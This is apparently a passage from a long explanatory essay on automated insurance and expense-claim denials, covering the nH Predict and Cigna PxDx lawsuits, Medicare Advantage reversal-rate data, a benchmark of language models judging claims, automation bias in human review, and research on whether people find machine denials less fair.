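The best-known figure about AI and denials is roughly 90%, which people sometimes quote as the error rate of a tool called nH Predict. It comes from the 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, in which the families of two deceased patients allege that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. No court has found this to be true, and even if it is, the figure doesn't cover denials that nobody appealed.

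nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles requests for care after a hospital stay. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the case as a putative class action, meaning that the plaintiffs want to represent a larger group but the court has not yet agreed to it. They allege that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used the tool to deny care in breach of patients' insurance agreements. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions. Optum describes it as a guide to the help a patient may need in a facility and at home, and says the lawsuit has no merit.

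Since the court let part of the case go ahead, the parties have spent much of the time arguing about evidence. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven disputed categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May, the court moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on class certification to September 14 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). The *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on August 17, shows that the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to add a new defence to the claim that patients overpaid for their insurance. The documents UnitedHealth must hand over may eventually show how closely naviHealth's staff followed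 the tool, which both sides' accounts depend on.

### Why reversal rates mislead

The reversal rate on appeal doesn't show how often automated denials are wrong, because it leaves out the denials nobody appealed. Suppose an insurer's software denies 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal, and 18 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has rechecked the other 9,980 denials. The software could have wrongly denied as few as 18 claims (0.18%) if all the unchecked denials were correct, or as many as 9,998 (99.98%) if they were all wrong.

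The 20 appeals are almost certainly not typical. A patient with a clear letter from a specialist is more likely to appeal than one with a weak case, and more likely to win, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But other patients with equally good letters may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that they can, so the unappealed denials could include thousands of strong cases.

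A reversal doesn't always prove that the denial was a mistake. The doctor may have left a test result out of the first request and sent it with the appeal, so the denial was reasonable at the time. Or the insurer may pay a $200 bill because contesting the appeal would cost more. A denial upheld on appeal may also be wrong, particularly if the insurer reviewed its own decision.

The figure is even less informative for small claims. Few employees will appeal over $40, so an employer could have no reversals and still wrongly deny late-checkout claims every week.

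### Official figures on Medicare Advantage

The same problem affects the best official data on US health cover, which come from Medicare Advantage plans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses figures that insurers must submit to the government. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%, counting partial denials. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed.

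Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all denials that insurers reversed, about 9.3%. They upheld another 2.2%, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%, or about 3.6 million denials. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from about 9% to about 98%. KFF, a health policy research organisation, also says that some successful appeals may have supplied documents missing from the first request.

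Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026) summarises KFF's analysis of the figures insurers posted for 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests and reversed 67% of the denials that patients appealed. Plans on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces denied 18% of requests and reversed 43% of appealed denials. These figures differ from the older ones partly because they come from a different source, so the difference doesn't show that insurers' decisions became stricter or more accurate between the two years.

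The US health department's inspector general examined how 19 insurers handled requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). The insurers denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

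naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. For UnitedHealth's own plans the figure was 99.7%, Becker's reports. These numbers are high enough to justify an investigation, but they do not show whether nH Predict influenced any of the decisions. Nor was naviHealth very different from the rest, because the average for all the insurers was already 95%.

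Reversal rates also vary widely by type of care. The same 19 insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. An overall reversal rate for an insurer or its software may therefore mainly reflect which treatments its patients requested.

### Measuring the true rate

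A payer could estimate its true error rate by having qualified people make new decisions on a random sample of denied claims. The sample would have to include denials that nobody appealed. The reviewers should not see the agent's recommendation or the original outcome, since either could influence them. The payer should also mix in some approved claims, so that the reviewers can't assume every claim was denied. This would also reveal wrongful approvals.

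Suppose the insurer with 10,000 denials draws 400 at random, and the reviewers would have paid 60 of them. The estimated rate of wrongful denial is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the insurer probably denied between 1,150 and 1,850 valid claims. Based on the 20 appeals alone, the number could have been anywhere from 18 to 9,998. Re-examining 400 claims also costs much less than re-examining all 10,000.

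The reviewers will also make mistakes, and these matter most when the agent is accurate. If 2% of denials are wrong but each reviewer misjudges 3% of files, the measured error rate will be about 4.9%, more than double the real one. Having two reviewers judge each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would remove much of this error. Reviewers should also record whether a claim was payable on the original documents or only on later ones, so that denials aren't counted as the agent's errors when it lacked the necessary documents.

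Checking denials for a small group of claimants requires a larger sample. In the inspector general's data, insurers denied 40% of requests from people already living in nursing homes, against 11% for everyone else. The difference may have a medical reason, since nursing home residents already receive some care. But if residents made up 5% of an insurer's denials, a random sample of 400 denials would include only about 20 of theirs, too few to tell whether that reason explains the difference.

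Michigan's review had the advantage of covering the cases nobody had appealed. But the reviewers knew that each case had ended in a finding of fraud, and by then the agency was under heavy pressure to reverse those findings.

### Language models on insurance claims

We can learn little about language models from MiDAS's failures, because these models can read a claimant's explanation rather than match it to a list. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities in China, gives some idea of how well these models judge claims. The researchers and claims experts broke insurance policies and laws into small true-or-false questions, such as whether an illness began during a waiting period. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then wrote 3,780 fictional claim files for car, property and health insurance. The researchers used fixed rules to work out whether the insurer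 should pay each claim, and how much.

In one worked example, a patient submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The policy does not cover 2,000 of it, and the patient has already received 10,000 from another source, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 7,000. But the treatment fell within a waiting period, when the policy normally pays nothing, and the patient is covered only because of an exception for accidents. A model that overlooks the exception will wrongly deny the whole claim, even if it could have done the arithmetic correctly.

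The six models tested made the right decision about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Every model did worst on medical claims, getting 65% to 74% of decisions right. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got 87% of decisions right on car insurance claims but only 70% on medical claims.

These results are much worse than the models' accuracy on the small questions would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 95.5% of those correctly, but it answered every question in a case correctly only 36.9% of the time. The average case has about 23 questions. If a model has a 95.5% chance of getting each one right, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 0.955 to the 23rd power, or roughly 35%, chance of getting them all right, which is close to the measured result. A vendor could therefore report very high accuracy on individual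 policy checks for an agent that often makes a mistake somewhere in a complicated claim.

In 48% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, the final decision was correct despite at least one wrong answer. The insurer would lose nothing from such an error, but the claimant might. If a model wrongly concluded that her policy had lapsed but correctly denied her claim under an exclusion, a notice giving both reasons would lead her to look for proof of payment that could not help her.

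The researchers also changed single facts in the files to test whether the models' conclusions changed as they should. When a model had judged one stage of the original claim correctly and the new fact should have reversed that judgment, the model got the new version wrong 29% to 40% of the time. This is worrying because an appeal often introduces a single new fact.

*InsClaimBench* does not report wrongful denials separately from wrongful approvals, so it is of limited use to a payer considering approve-only automation, in which every denial goes to a person. A model that is 80% accurate makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 claims. If most of those are wrongful denials, human review could correct many of them, but any wrongful approvals would be paid without review. The accuracy figures that expense vendors publish don't separate the two kinds of mistake either. *InsClaimBench* also does not compare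 groups of claimants, so it cannot show whether a model is harsher on, say, people who write poor English.

There are other reasons not to apply the results directly to an employer's agent. None of the cases is an expense claim, and a hotel bill usually involves far fewer than 23 questions. Three of the six models are "Flash" versions, built for speed and low cost, so the strongest models might do better. But the researchers acknowledge that real claims are harder, because real files have missing pages and contradictory statements and the fictional ones mostly don't.

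### How accurate are people?

Four claims experts did much better than the models on the same test. They judged about 10% of the case families without seeing the answers and made the right payment decision 96.8% of the time. Some of their advantage may have come from having the text of all the rules, since the models had only the claim file when they decided whether to pay.

Even with tidy files and the rules in front of them, each pair of experts disagreed on about 9% of the individual questions. An employer that tests its agent against one manager's decisions should expect some disagreement even if the agent makes no mistakes.

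Everyday human decisions look less accurate, though the evidence is indirect. In Michigan, the agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved an investigator. In the year to September 2016, after the agency had switched off automatic fraud findings, judges changed its decision in 41% of the appeals they heard. Appealed decisions may not be typical, however, and some claimants brought evidence to the hearing that the agency had never seen.

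Insurers are also inconsistent with one another. Medicare Advantage plans are not allowed to apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, yet the share of nursing-facility requests they denied in June 2024 ranged from 0.4% to 23%, according to HHS OIG. Some insurers had sicker patients or more careful doctors, but this is unlikely to explain a more than fiftyfold difference. At least some insurers were probably denying or approving too many requests, whatever mix of staff and software they used.

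In a fair comparison, an agent and ordinary claims staff would work from the same real files and policy, with no more time than the staff normally get. The experts in *InsClaimBench* received the equivalent of 35 days' pay, whereas the manager who decides whether the engineer gets her $40 may have a dozen other expense reports to approve the same morning.

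## Does a human reviewer catch wrongful denials?

Approve-only automation protects claimants only if a human reviewer notices when a proposed denial is wrong. Research suggests that people who work with software recommendations often miss the mistakes. But in one well-documented case, staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania overruled many of the software's mistakes. Whether reviewers catch errors seems to depend a lot on what they can see and how long they have to look at it.

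### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to software and check less carefully than one would without it. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). The engineer's manager makes this error if he accepts the agent's recommendation to deny her $40 late checkout without reading her note about the moved meeting. Automation bias can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software did not raise it, as when an auditor looks only at flagged expenses and misses a fake receipt.

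The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to ignore software after seeing it make mistakes, even when its advice is good. A manager who has seen the agent wrongly flag a bottle of water may approve the next ten flagged claims without checking them, including a duplicate hotel bill.

An employer can't tell these tendencies apart by counting how often managers overrule the agent. Suppose the agent proposes to deny 100 claims and 20 of those denials would be wrong. One manager overrules 18 of the proposed denials, including 16 of the wrong ones. Another also overrules 18 but picks them at random, so about four are wrong. Both have an override rate of 18%, but the first manager leaves four wrongful denials in place and the second leaves about 16.

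Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault from cockpit instruments, where a correct answer already exists. They have mostly studied algorithm aversion in predictions, such as sales forecasts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the type of task helps predict which tendency will dominate. Checking a claim is closer to diagnosis, because the receipt, the policy and the facts of the trip exist when the manager decides. Automation bias, which leaves wrongful denials in place, is therefore probably the greater danger.

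### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

A rule against solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy because most such laws, read literally, require only a nominal human review. Green thinks these laws may even encourage organisations to add a person who just signs off on the decisions. The same objection applies to the state laws that prohibit AI as the "sole basis" of a denial.

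Green also criticises laws that let software decide first and give people a right to human review afterwards. The person already harmed by the decision must ask for the review. Many people don't know they have this right, or they lack the means to use it, and a correction can take a long time. Approve-only automation avoids this problem in principle, because a human reviews the claim before it is denied.

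Green mainly argues that people are bad at judging when software is wrong. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. This is a concern for expense agents, which typically cite a passage of the policy. A manager who reads that the policy excludes "optional extras" will see that the quotation is accurate, but may not ask whether the late checkout was optional.

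Part of Green's evidence is less relevant to claims. Studies in several US jurisdictions found that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. But a manager who overrules an agent's proposed denial has to pay the claim. If that is a mistake, the employer loses $40 and the engineer loses nothing. The engineer is at risk mainly when the manager agrees to a denial too easily.

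Much of the research Green cites also concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A manager can check a hotel bill, but that only helps if he does it.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a software risk score in sentencing, and it upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any decisions. Similarly, if an employer's managers examine every proposed denial from scratch, the agent saves them no time on denials, but if they don't, the agent is in practice deciding some of them.

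The employer's best answer is that the agent saves time on approvals, which are the great majority of claims. If it flags 20 claims out of 1,000, a manager could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under three and a half hours. Most employers can spare that time, but only while the agent flags few claims.

### Hotline staff who overruled wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case in which people did catch errors. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20, using records of things like earlier contact with welfare services and the courts. If the software scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, it labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval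 to decide against it.

The county later discovered that a glitch had distorted some of the scores. Often a database query had wrongly returned a zero, so the software treated something in a family's history as if it had never happened. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared the staff's decisions with both versions. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the software was introduced, excluding those in which staff had no choice.

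The staff's decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because social workers who visited the families provided services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low and in only 15% of the others.

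The staff did less well with false alarms. They investigated 57% of the cases that the software labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the cases it labelled mandatory. Below the highest scores, the researchers saw no comparably clear pattern for families whose scores were too high.

A proposed denial is more like a false alarm than a missed risk, because the software has flagged a problem and, to overrule it, the reviewer has to conclude that there isn't one. If managers overruled only 43% of an agent's wrongful denials, the other 57% would go through. The comparison is rough, since a family with an inflated score might still have needed a visit for another reason.

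De-Arteaga and colleagues think a key reason the staff succeeded was that they could see the underlying records. Workers had the information from the call and could open the county's data, which still contained the correct history when the score did not reflect it. They had also done the job before the software arrived, so they knew how to read the records without it. A manager who has never checked an expense report without an agent may find this harder.

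The software also showed only a score, without the information behind it. The researchers suspect that if it had shown that information, workers might have noticed the glitch, or might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. They could not test any of these explanations, because they were studying decisions the staff had already made. Green acknowledges the study but cites many more that point the other way.

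### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of the company's medical directors had signed the denial letter. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the same doctor had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

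Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for particular illnesses and picked out those that didn't match. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening any patient files. One doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Four minutes per claim would have taken 20,000 hours, the full-time work of about 60 doctors for those two months.

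Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, said that reviewing a small claim used to cost more than paying it. A normal denial involved a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna paid many cheap claims until PxDx made them worth denying. In 2014, Cigna estimated that if it added one nerve test to the PxDx list, it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

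Something similar could happen with expenses. The engineer's manager would probably not spend 20 minutes working out whether a $40 late checkout breaks the policy. But once an agent has found the passage and drafted the reason, he can deny the claim with one click. An agent that only recommends denials can therefore lead to more of them, even if a person approves each one.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and it disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't keep anyone from getting care. Muney said the system just identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

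That may be true of many of the claims, but an independent reviewer found it was not true of van Terheyden's. On his first appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. He then appealed outside the company, and seven months after the blood test, an independent doctor read his medical record and concluded that the test was justified. Cigna eventually paid. We can't tell from one case how often PxDx was wrong. But few people would pursue a $350 bill through two appeals, and van Terheyden had the advantage of being a doctor.

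### The lawsuit over PxDx

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that the PxDx system had decided instead. Cigna replied that its doctors used the system, so a medical director had made each decision.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that a plan with this wording does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling helps anyone challenging nominal review, but it rests on the wording of these particular plans. On a motion to dismiss, the court also had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so it did not determine what Cigna's doctors had done.

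The patients lost on other points. The judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six could not pursue the complaint about PxDx because Cigna submitted evidence that it sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to them, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A fourth had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, though he said he learned that Cigna was using the system only from the 2023 article. The judge dismissed his claim under California's unfair competition law as too late because the letter had given him enough information to sue years earlier.

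Cigna still disputes the central facts. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial only if they agreed.

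Even if that account is correct, the doctors mostly looked at the same information the system had already compared. They could notice if PxDx had misapplied its list, but they could not easily tell when a patient's history justified an unusual test, because that history was in a file the account does not mention. Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem when its staff used the same decision trees as the software to make fraud findings.

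The court has set the trial for November 30, 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and two of the original six patients were still plaintiffs. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes October 29, 2026, as the date for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a larger group. The lawyers are sharing evidence with a similar case against Cigna in Connecticut, and testimony in the two cases may show how long the doctors spent on each claim.

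### When the records are wrong too

The original records don't help a reviewer if they are out of date. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) analysed this risk in Avola, software that a Dutch city uses to assess eligibility for welfare benefits. Avola applies fixed rules based on benefits law, and a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers consulted eight people from the city government, the municipal ombudsman and civil society groups, then used a method from safety engineering to work out how the process could fail.

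In one of their scenarios, a government database contains outdated information about an applicant, perhaps because she has not reported a change or a server has failed. Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts and recommends a denial. The caseworker assumes that software that simply implements the law can't be biased or mistaken, so he approves the recommendation, and she loses a benefit she is entitled to.

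The researchers did not observe this hypothetical scenario, and none of their eight participants was a caseworker, but they found several reasons to take it seriously. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola may have to write a justification, which quality-control staff then check, so agreeing is less work. If the applicant complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for her case. The city's assessment of the system's effect on people's rights gave no error rate and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city therefore can't say how often caseworkers miss a mistake of this kind.

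The same thing could happen to the engineer. Suppose the client moved their morning meeting by phone, so her work calendar still shows the old time. The agent concludes that the late checkout had no business purpose. Her manager checks the calendar himself and makes the same mistake. Checking the original record wasn't enough, because he also needed to ask her whether the meeting had moved.

### What makes a review real

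A reviewer needs enough time to examine the claim. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely more on software when they are under time pressure or their tasks are complicated. No single minimum time would suit every claim, since a manager can confirm a duplicate receipt in seconds. But an employer could record how long each review takes and, if a manager denies a disputed late checkout in two seconds, treat that claim as unreviewed. A long review time is weaker evidence that the manager examined the claim, because he may have left the page open while doing something else.

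The reviewer also needs the original evidence, which for a hotel bill means the receipt, the full policy and the employee's explanation. The Allegheny study supports this but does not prove it, because all the staff had access to the records and there was no comparison group without access. As the Avola scenario suggests, the reviewer should also be able to contact the claimant before denying the claim.

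Reviewers need the authority to overrule the software, but there is good evidence that having it isn't enough. Green points out that judges and many other officials already have this authority and tend to use it badly. Cigna's medical directors presumably had it too.

Reviewers should not suffer for disagreeing with the system. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who opens files will look slow on such a measure, even if nobody criticises her. A modest obstacle to disagreeing may not matter much, since hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a mandatory label and still overruled it about a third of the time.

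The effect of requiring written reasons may depend on which decisions require them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. But if a manager must give reasons only when he overrules the agent, he has an incentive to agree with it. The employer should instead require reasons when the manager denies a claim. He would then have to write two sentences to refuse the engineer's $40 and nothing to pay it. The duty to corroborate in California's SB 947 follows a similar logic for discipline. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate, and the case for requiring them for denials also rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

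Of these conditions, having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation has the most direct experimental support. Green cites two studies in which prompts of this kind improved the decisions people made with software, though he doesn't claim that they remove automation bias. Expense products could add this step fairly easily. Ramp's list of reimbursements "ready to reject" instead shows reviewers the recommendation before they open the claim.

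Approve-only automation makes this condition harder to meet. If the agent approves every claim it classifies as valid, a manager who receives a claim knows that the agent flagged it, even if the employer hides the recommendation. Mixing valid claims with the flagged ones would help, as it does when a payer rechecks a sample of denials. But adding one valid claim for every flagged claim would double the managers' work, and some employees would wait longer for their money.

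As a last condition, the payer should test its reviewers with seeded cases, which are claims with a known answer and a deliberately wrong recommendation. The glitch in Allegheny County was an accidental test of this kind, and is the reason anyone knows how often the staff caught mistakes. It can't show whether regular testing would make reviewers more careful.

An employer could take 50 old claims that several experienced people agree it was right to pay, attach a recommendation to deny each one, and add them to the managers' queues over a few months. Nobody would lose money, because the employees have already been paid. If the managers corrected 30 of the 50, they would have caught 60% of the wrongful denials, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The employer should also include some claims that break the policy, since a manager who approves everything would otherwise get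 a perfect score.

Green wants public agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. An employer could do the same by running this test before letting an agent recommend denials. If managers caught only 10 of the 50 mistakes, having them review every proposed denial would do little to protect employees, and the employer would need to improve the agent or stop it from recommending denials.

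## Do people find a denial less fair when a machine makes it?

Even if human reviewers caught every wrongful denial, claimants might still care whether a person or a machine had denied their claim. Experiments only partly support the common assumption that a denial feels less fair when it comes from a machine. Some researchers found that people consider algorithms less fair than managers, but that this holds for favorable decisions as well as unfavorable ones. Others found that people mind a machine's denial no more than a person's, or slightly less.

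### A fair outcome and a fair procedure

Suppose the policy covers the engineer's $40 late checkout, but her manager decides her claim by tossing a coin. If the coin comes up in her favour, the outcome is fair but the procedure isn't. If he instead reads her note, asks the client about the meeting and then denies the claim because he misreads the policy, the procedure is reasonably fair but she wrongly loses $40.

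An outcome can also be favourable without being fair. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) distinguishes between how good a decision is for the person who receives it and how fairly it treats others. If an employee wanted the room for a nap and got her $40 back, the outcome is favourable to her, but colleagues who paid for their own naps might call it unfair.

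For an expense claim, a fair procedure lets the engineer explain why she needed the room before anyone decides. It treats her the same as a colleague with an identical bill. If the answer is no, she gets the real reason, in a message that doesn't imply she was trying to cheat. She can also have the decision corrected if it was based on a mistake. A fixed rule is consistent but doesn't account for a moved meeting. A language-model agent can process her note and write a polite explanation, but she may not believe it took her note seriously.

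*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) explains why employees might find an algorithm's decision either more or less fair than a manager's. People consider a procedure fairer when it is consistent, free of personal bias and based on accurate information. An algorithm seems to remove the manager's biases, but employees may expect it to judge them only on what can be measured and miss the context.

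### Good news and bad news

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, customers reacted about the same to a denial whether an algorithm or a person made it, but they reacted differently to approvals. When Gizem Yalcin, a marketing researcher, and her colleagues asked managers to predict these reactions, most expected customers to mind an algorithm's denials more than a person's and to see little difference between approvals.

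*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of decisions about customers, such as loan and membership applications. People reacted less positively when an algorithm approved them than when a person did. The difference was smaller for denials, and Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site, reports that people were equally unhappy whether an algorithm or a person denied them.

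The researchers think this happens because people like to take credit for good news and avoid blame for bad news. An applicant admitted to a club can more easily feel that she impressed a person than that she impressed software. Co-author Stefano Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that after a denial, customers blame the decision-maker "no matter who or what made the decision".

The difference for approvals probably matters less with expense claims. Few people take pride in getting $180 back for a hotel, so the engineer is unlikely to care whether a person or an agent approves her bill.

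Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found in *Bad News?* (2023) that people sometimes take bad news better from AI. In their experiments on offers of products and services, people who received a worse offer than expected were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI agent than from a person. When the offer was better than expected, they responded better to a person. The researchers' explanation is that people suspect a human seller of selfishness when the offer is bad and credit him with kindness when it is good, but attribute weaker intentions of either kind to AI.

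Making the AI seem more human strengthened these perceived intentions. People might therefore blame an expense agent more for a denial if it has a human name and a cheerful manner. But the cases differ, because a buyer can walk away from a bad offer, while the engineer has already spent the $40 and believes her employer owes it to her.

### Employees who don't get a bonus

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people, mostly about decisions at work. In one, 421 US adults imagined a dispute with a coworker over credit for a project and a bonus. The decision came either from an HR manager with ten years' experience or from an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was.

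Among participants denied the bonus, the AI scored 0.53 points higher than the manager. Among those who got it, the manager scored 0.31 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who rated the decision-maker as fairer also found the denial more acceptable.

Fairness ratings depended far more on the decision than on who made it. Denying the bonus lowered the manager's fairness score by 2.35 points, more than four times the gap between the manager and the AI. Similarly, in Christina Pfeuffer's experiment with 929 people on AI systems that allocate resources, whether the outcome favoured people was the strongest single predictor of how fair they considered the system.

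In one of Choi and Chao's experiments, 218 students were asked to click on dots as they appeared on a screen and told that either an AI or a research assistant would judge their practice round. Everyone then had to do five more rounds, a small but real burden, whatever their score. The students rated the AI as fairer, apparently because they saw it as unemotional. Those who gave higher fairness ratings also did better in the final round, though this doesn't prove that a sense of fairness made them try harder.

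In the largest experiment, none of the 1,092 participants got the bonus, and the AI and the manager used the same company manuals. Choi and Chao report each group's ratings as differences from the overall average, which implies that participants rated the AI only about 0.3 points fairer than the manager. Another group, who first read that AI can learn biases from managers' past decisions, did not rate the AI as significantly fairer than a human manager.

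### Studies that favour human managers

Newman and colleagues got a different result. They told 199 online participants that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either an algorithm or managers had chosen the employees. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm 4.21 for fairness and the managers 4.92, a difference of half a standard deviation. The gap did not differ significantly between layoffs and promotions. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less consideration to qualities such as leadership and attitude.

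The researchers then surveyed 1,654 employees of a large private university about a possible new system for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. The employees already knew that HR changes were coming, so the proposal was believable. They rated an HR algorithm 3.35 for fairness and an HR team 3.52, a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Both scores were below the middle of the scale. Basing decisions on numbers such as hours worked, rather than on qualities such as leadership, lowered the score by 0.28 points, more than replacing the team with an algorithm did.

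In four studies by Krishna Savani of The Hong Kong Polytechnic University and co-authors, participants who played job applicants also considered recruitment by algorithm less fair than recruitment by people, whether or not they succeeded. This may be because they doubted that an algorithm could recognise what was unique about them.

Earlier research was just as divided. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 review, covers fourteen studies that compared people with algorithms and describes their results as ambiguous.

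Choi and Chao suggest that the difference depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Applicants hoping for something new may care more about who gives them good news, while employees defending what they already have may care more about who gives them bad news. The engineer has already paid the hotel, so on this theory she might consider a denial from an agent fairer than one from her manager. But Choi and Chao proposed the theory after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit Newman's layoff experiment, where participants rated the algorithm as less fair even though the workers were losing their jobs.

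Another possibility is that each scenario raises a different suspicion. The loser of a dispute between coworkers can easily suspect the manager of favouritism. With layoffs, people may worry more that an algorithm will overlook what a good employee contributes. An expense claim could raise either suspicion. The engineer may prefer the agent if the manager approved a friend's late checkout last week, but she may want to talk to a person if the dispute is about why she needed the room.

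None of these researchers found what managers expected, that people mind an algorithm more for denials than for approvals. Employees' sense of fairness is therefore a weak reason to automate approvals but not denials, though there may be better moral reasons.

### A person who can adjust the answer

Newman and colleagues also tested decisions that involve both software and a person, as many real ones do. They asked 189 people about a company's year-end bonuses. In one version an algorithm set the bonuses alone, and in another an HR team could then adjust the algorithm's bonuses by up to 10%. In the other two, the HR team set the bonuses, either alone or with the option of consulting an algorithm. Participants considered the two versions led by an algorithm less fair than the two led by people, by nearly half a standard deviation.

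Under approve-only automation, the engineer's manager has more power than that HR team, because he can completely reverse the agent's recommendation. But if he sees her claim only because the agent flagged it, she may still feel that the agent led the process. She might consider it fairer if he made up his mind before seeing the recommendation. Deciding first also seems to help reviewers catch mistakes.

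Letting employees explain themselves may not be enough if they doubt the explanation will count. Newman and colleagues described a performance review to 197 students and listed in detail what it would consider. Employees could record a video to put their results in context. The students still rated the review's fairness 3.87 when an algorithm conducted it and 4.35 when a manager did. They also thought the algorithm would be worse at putting the information in context.

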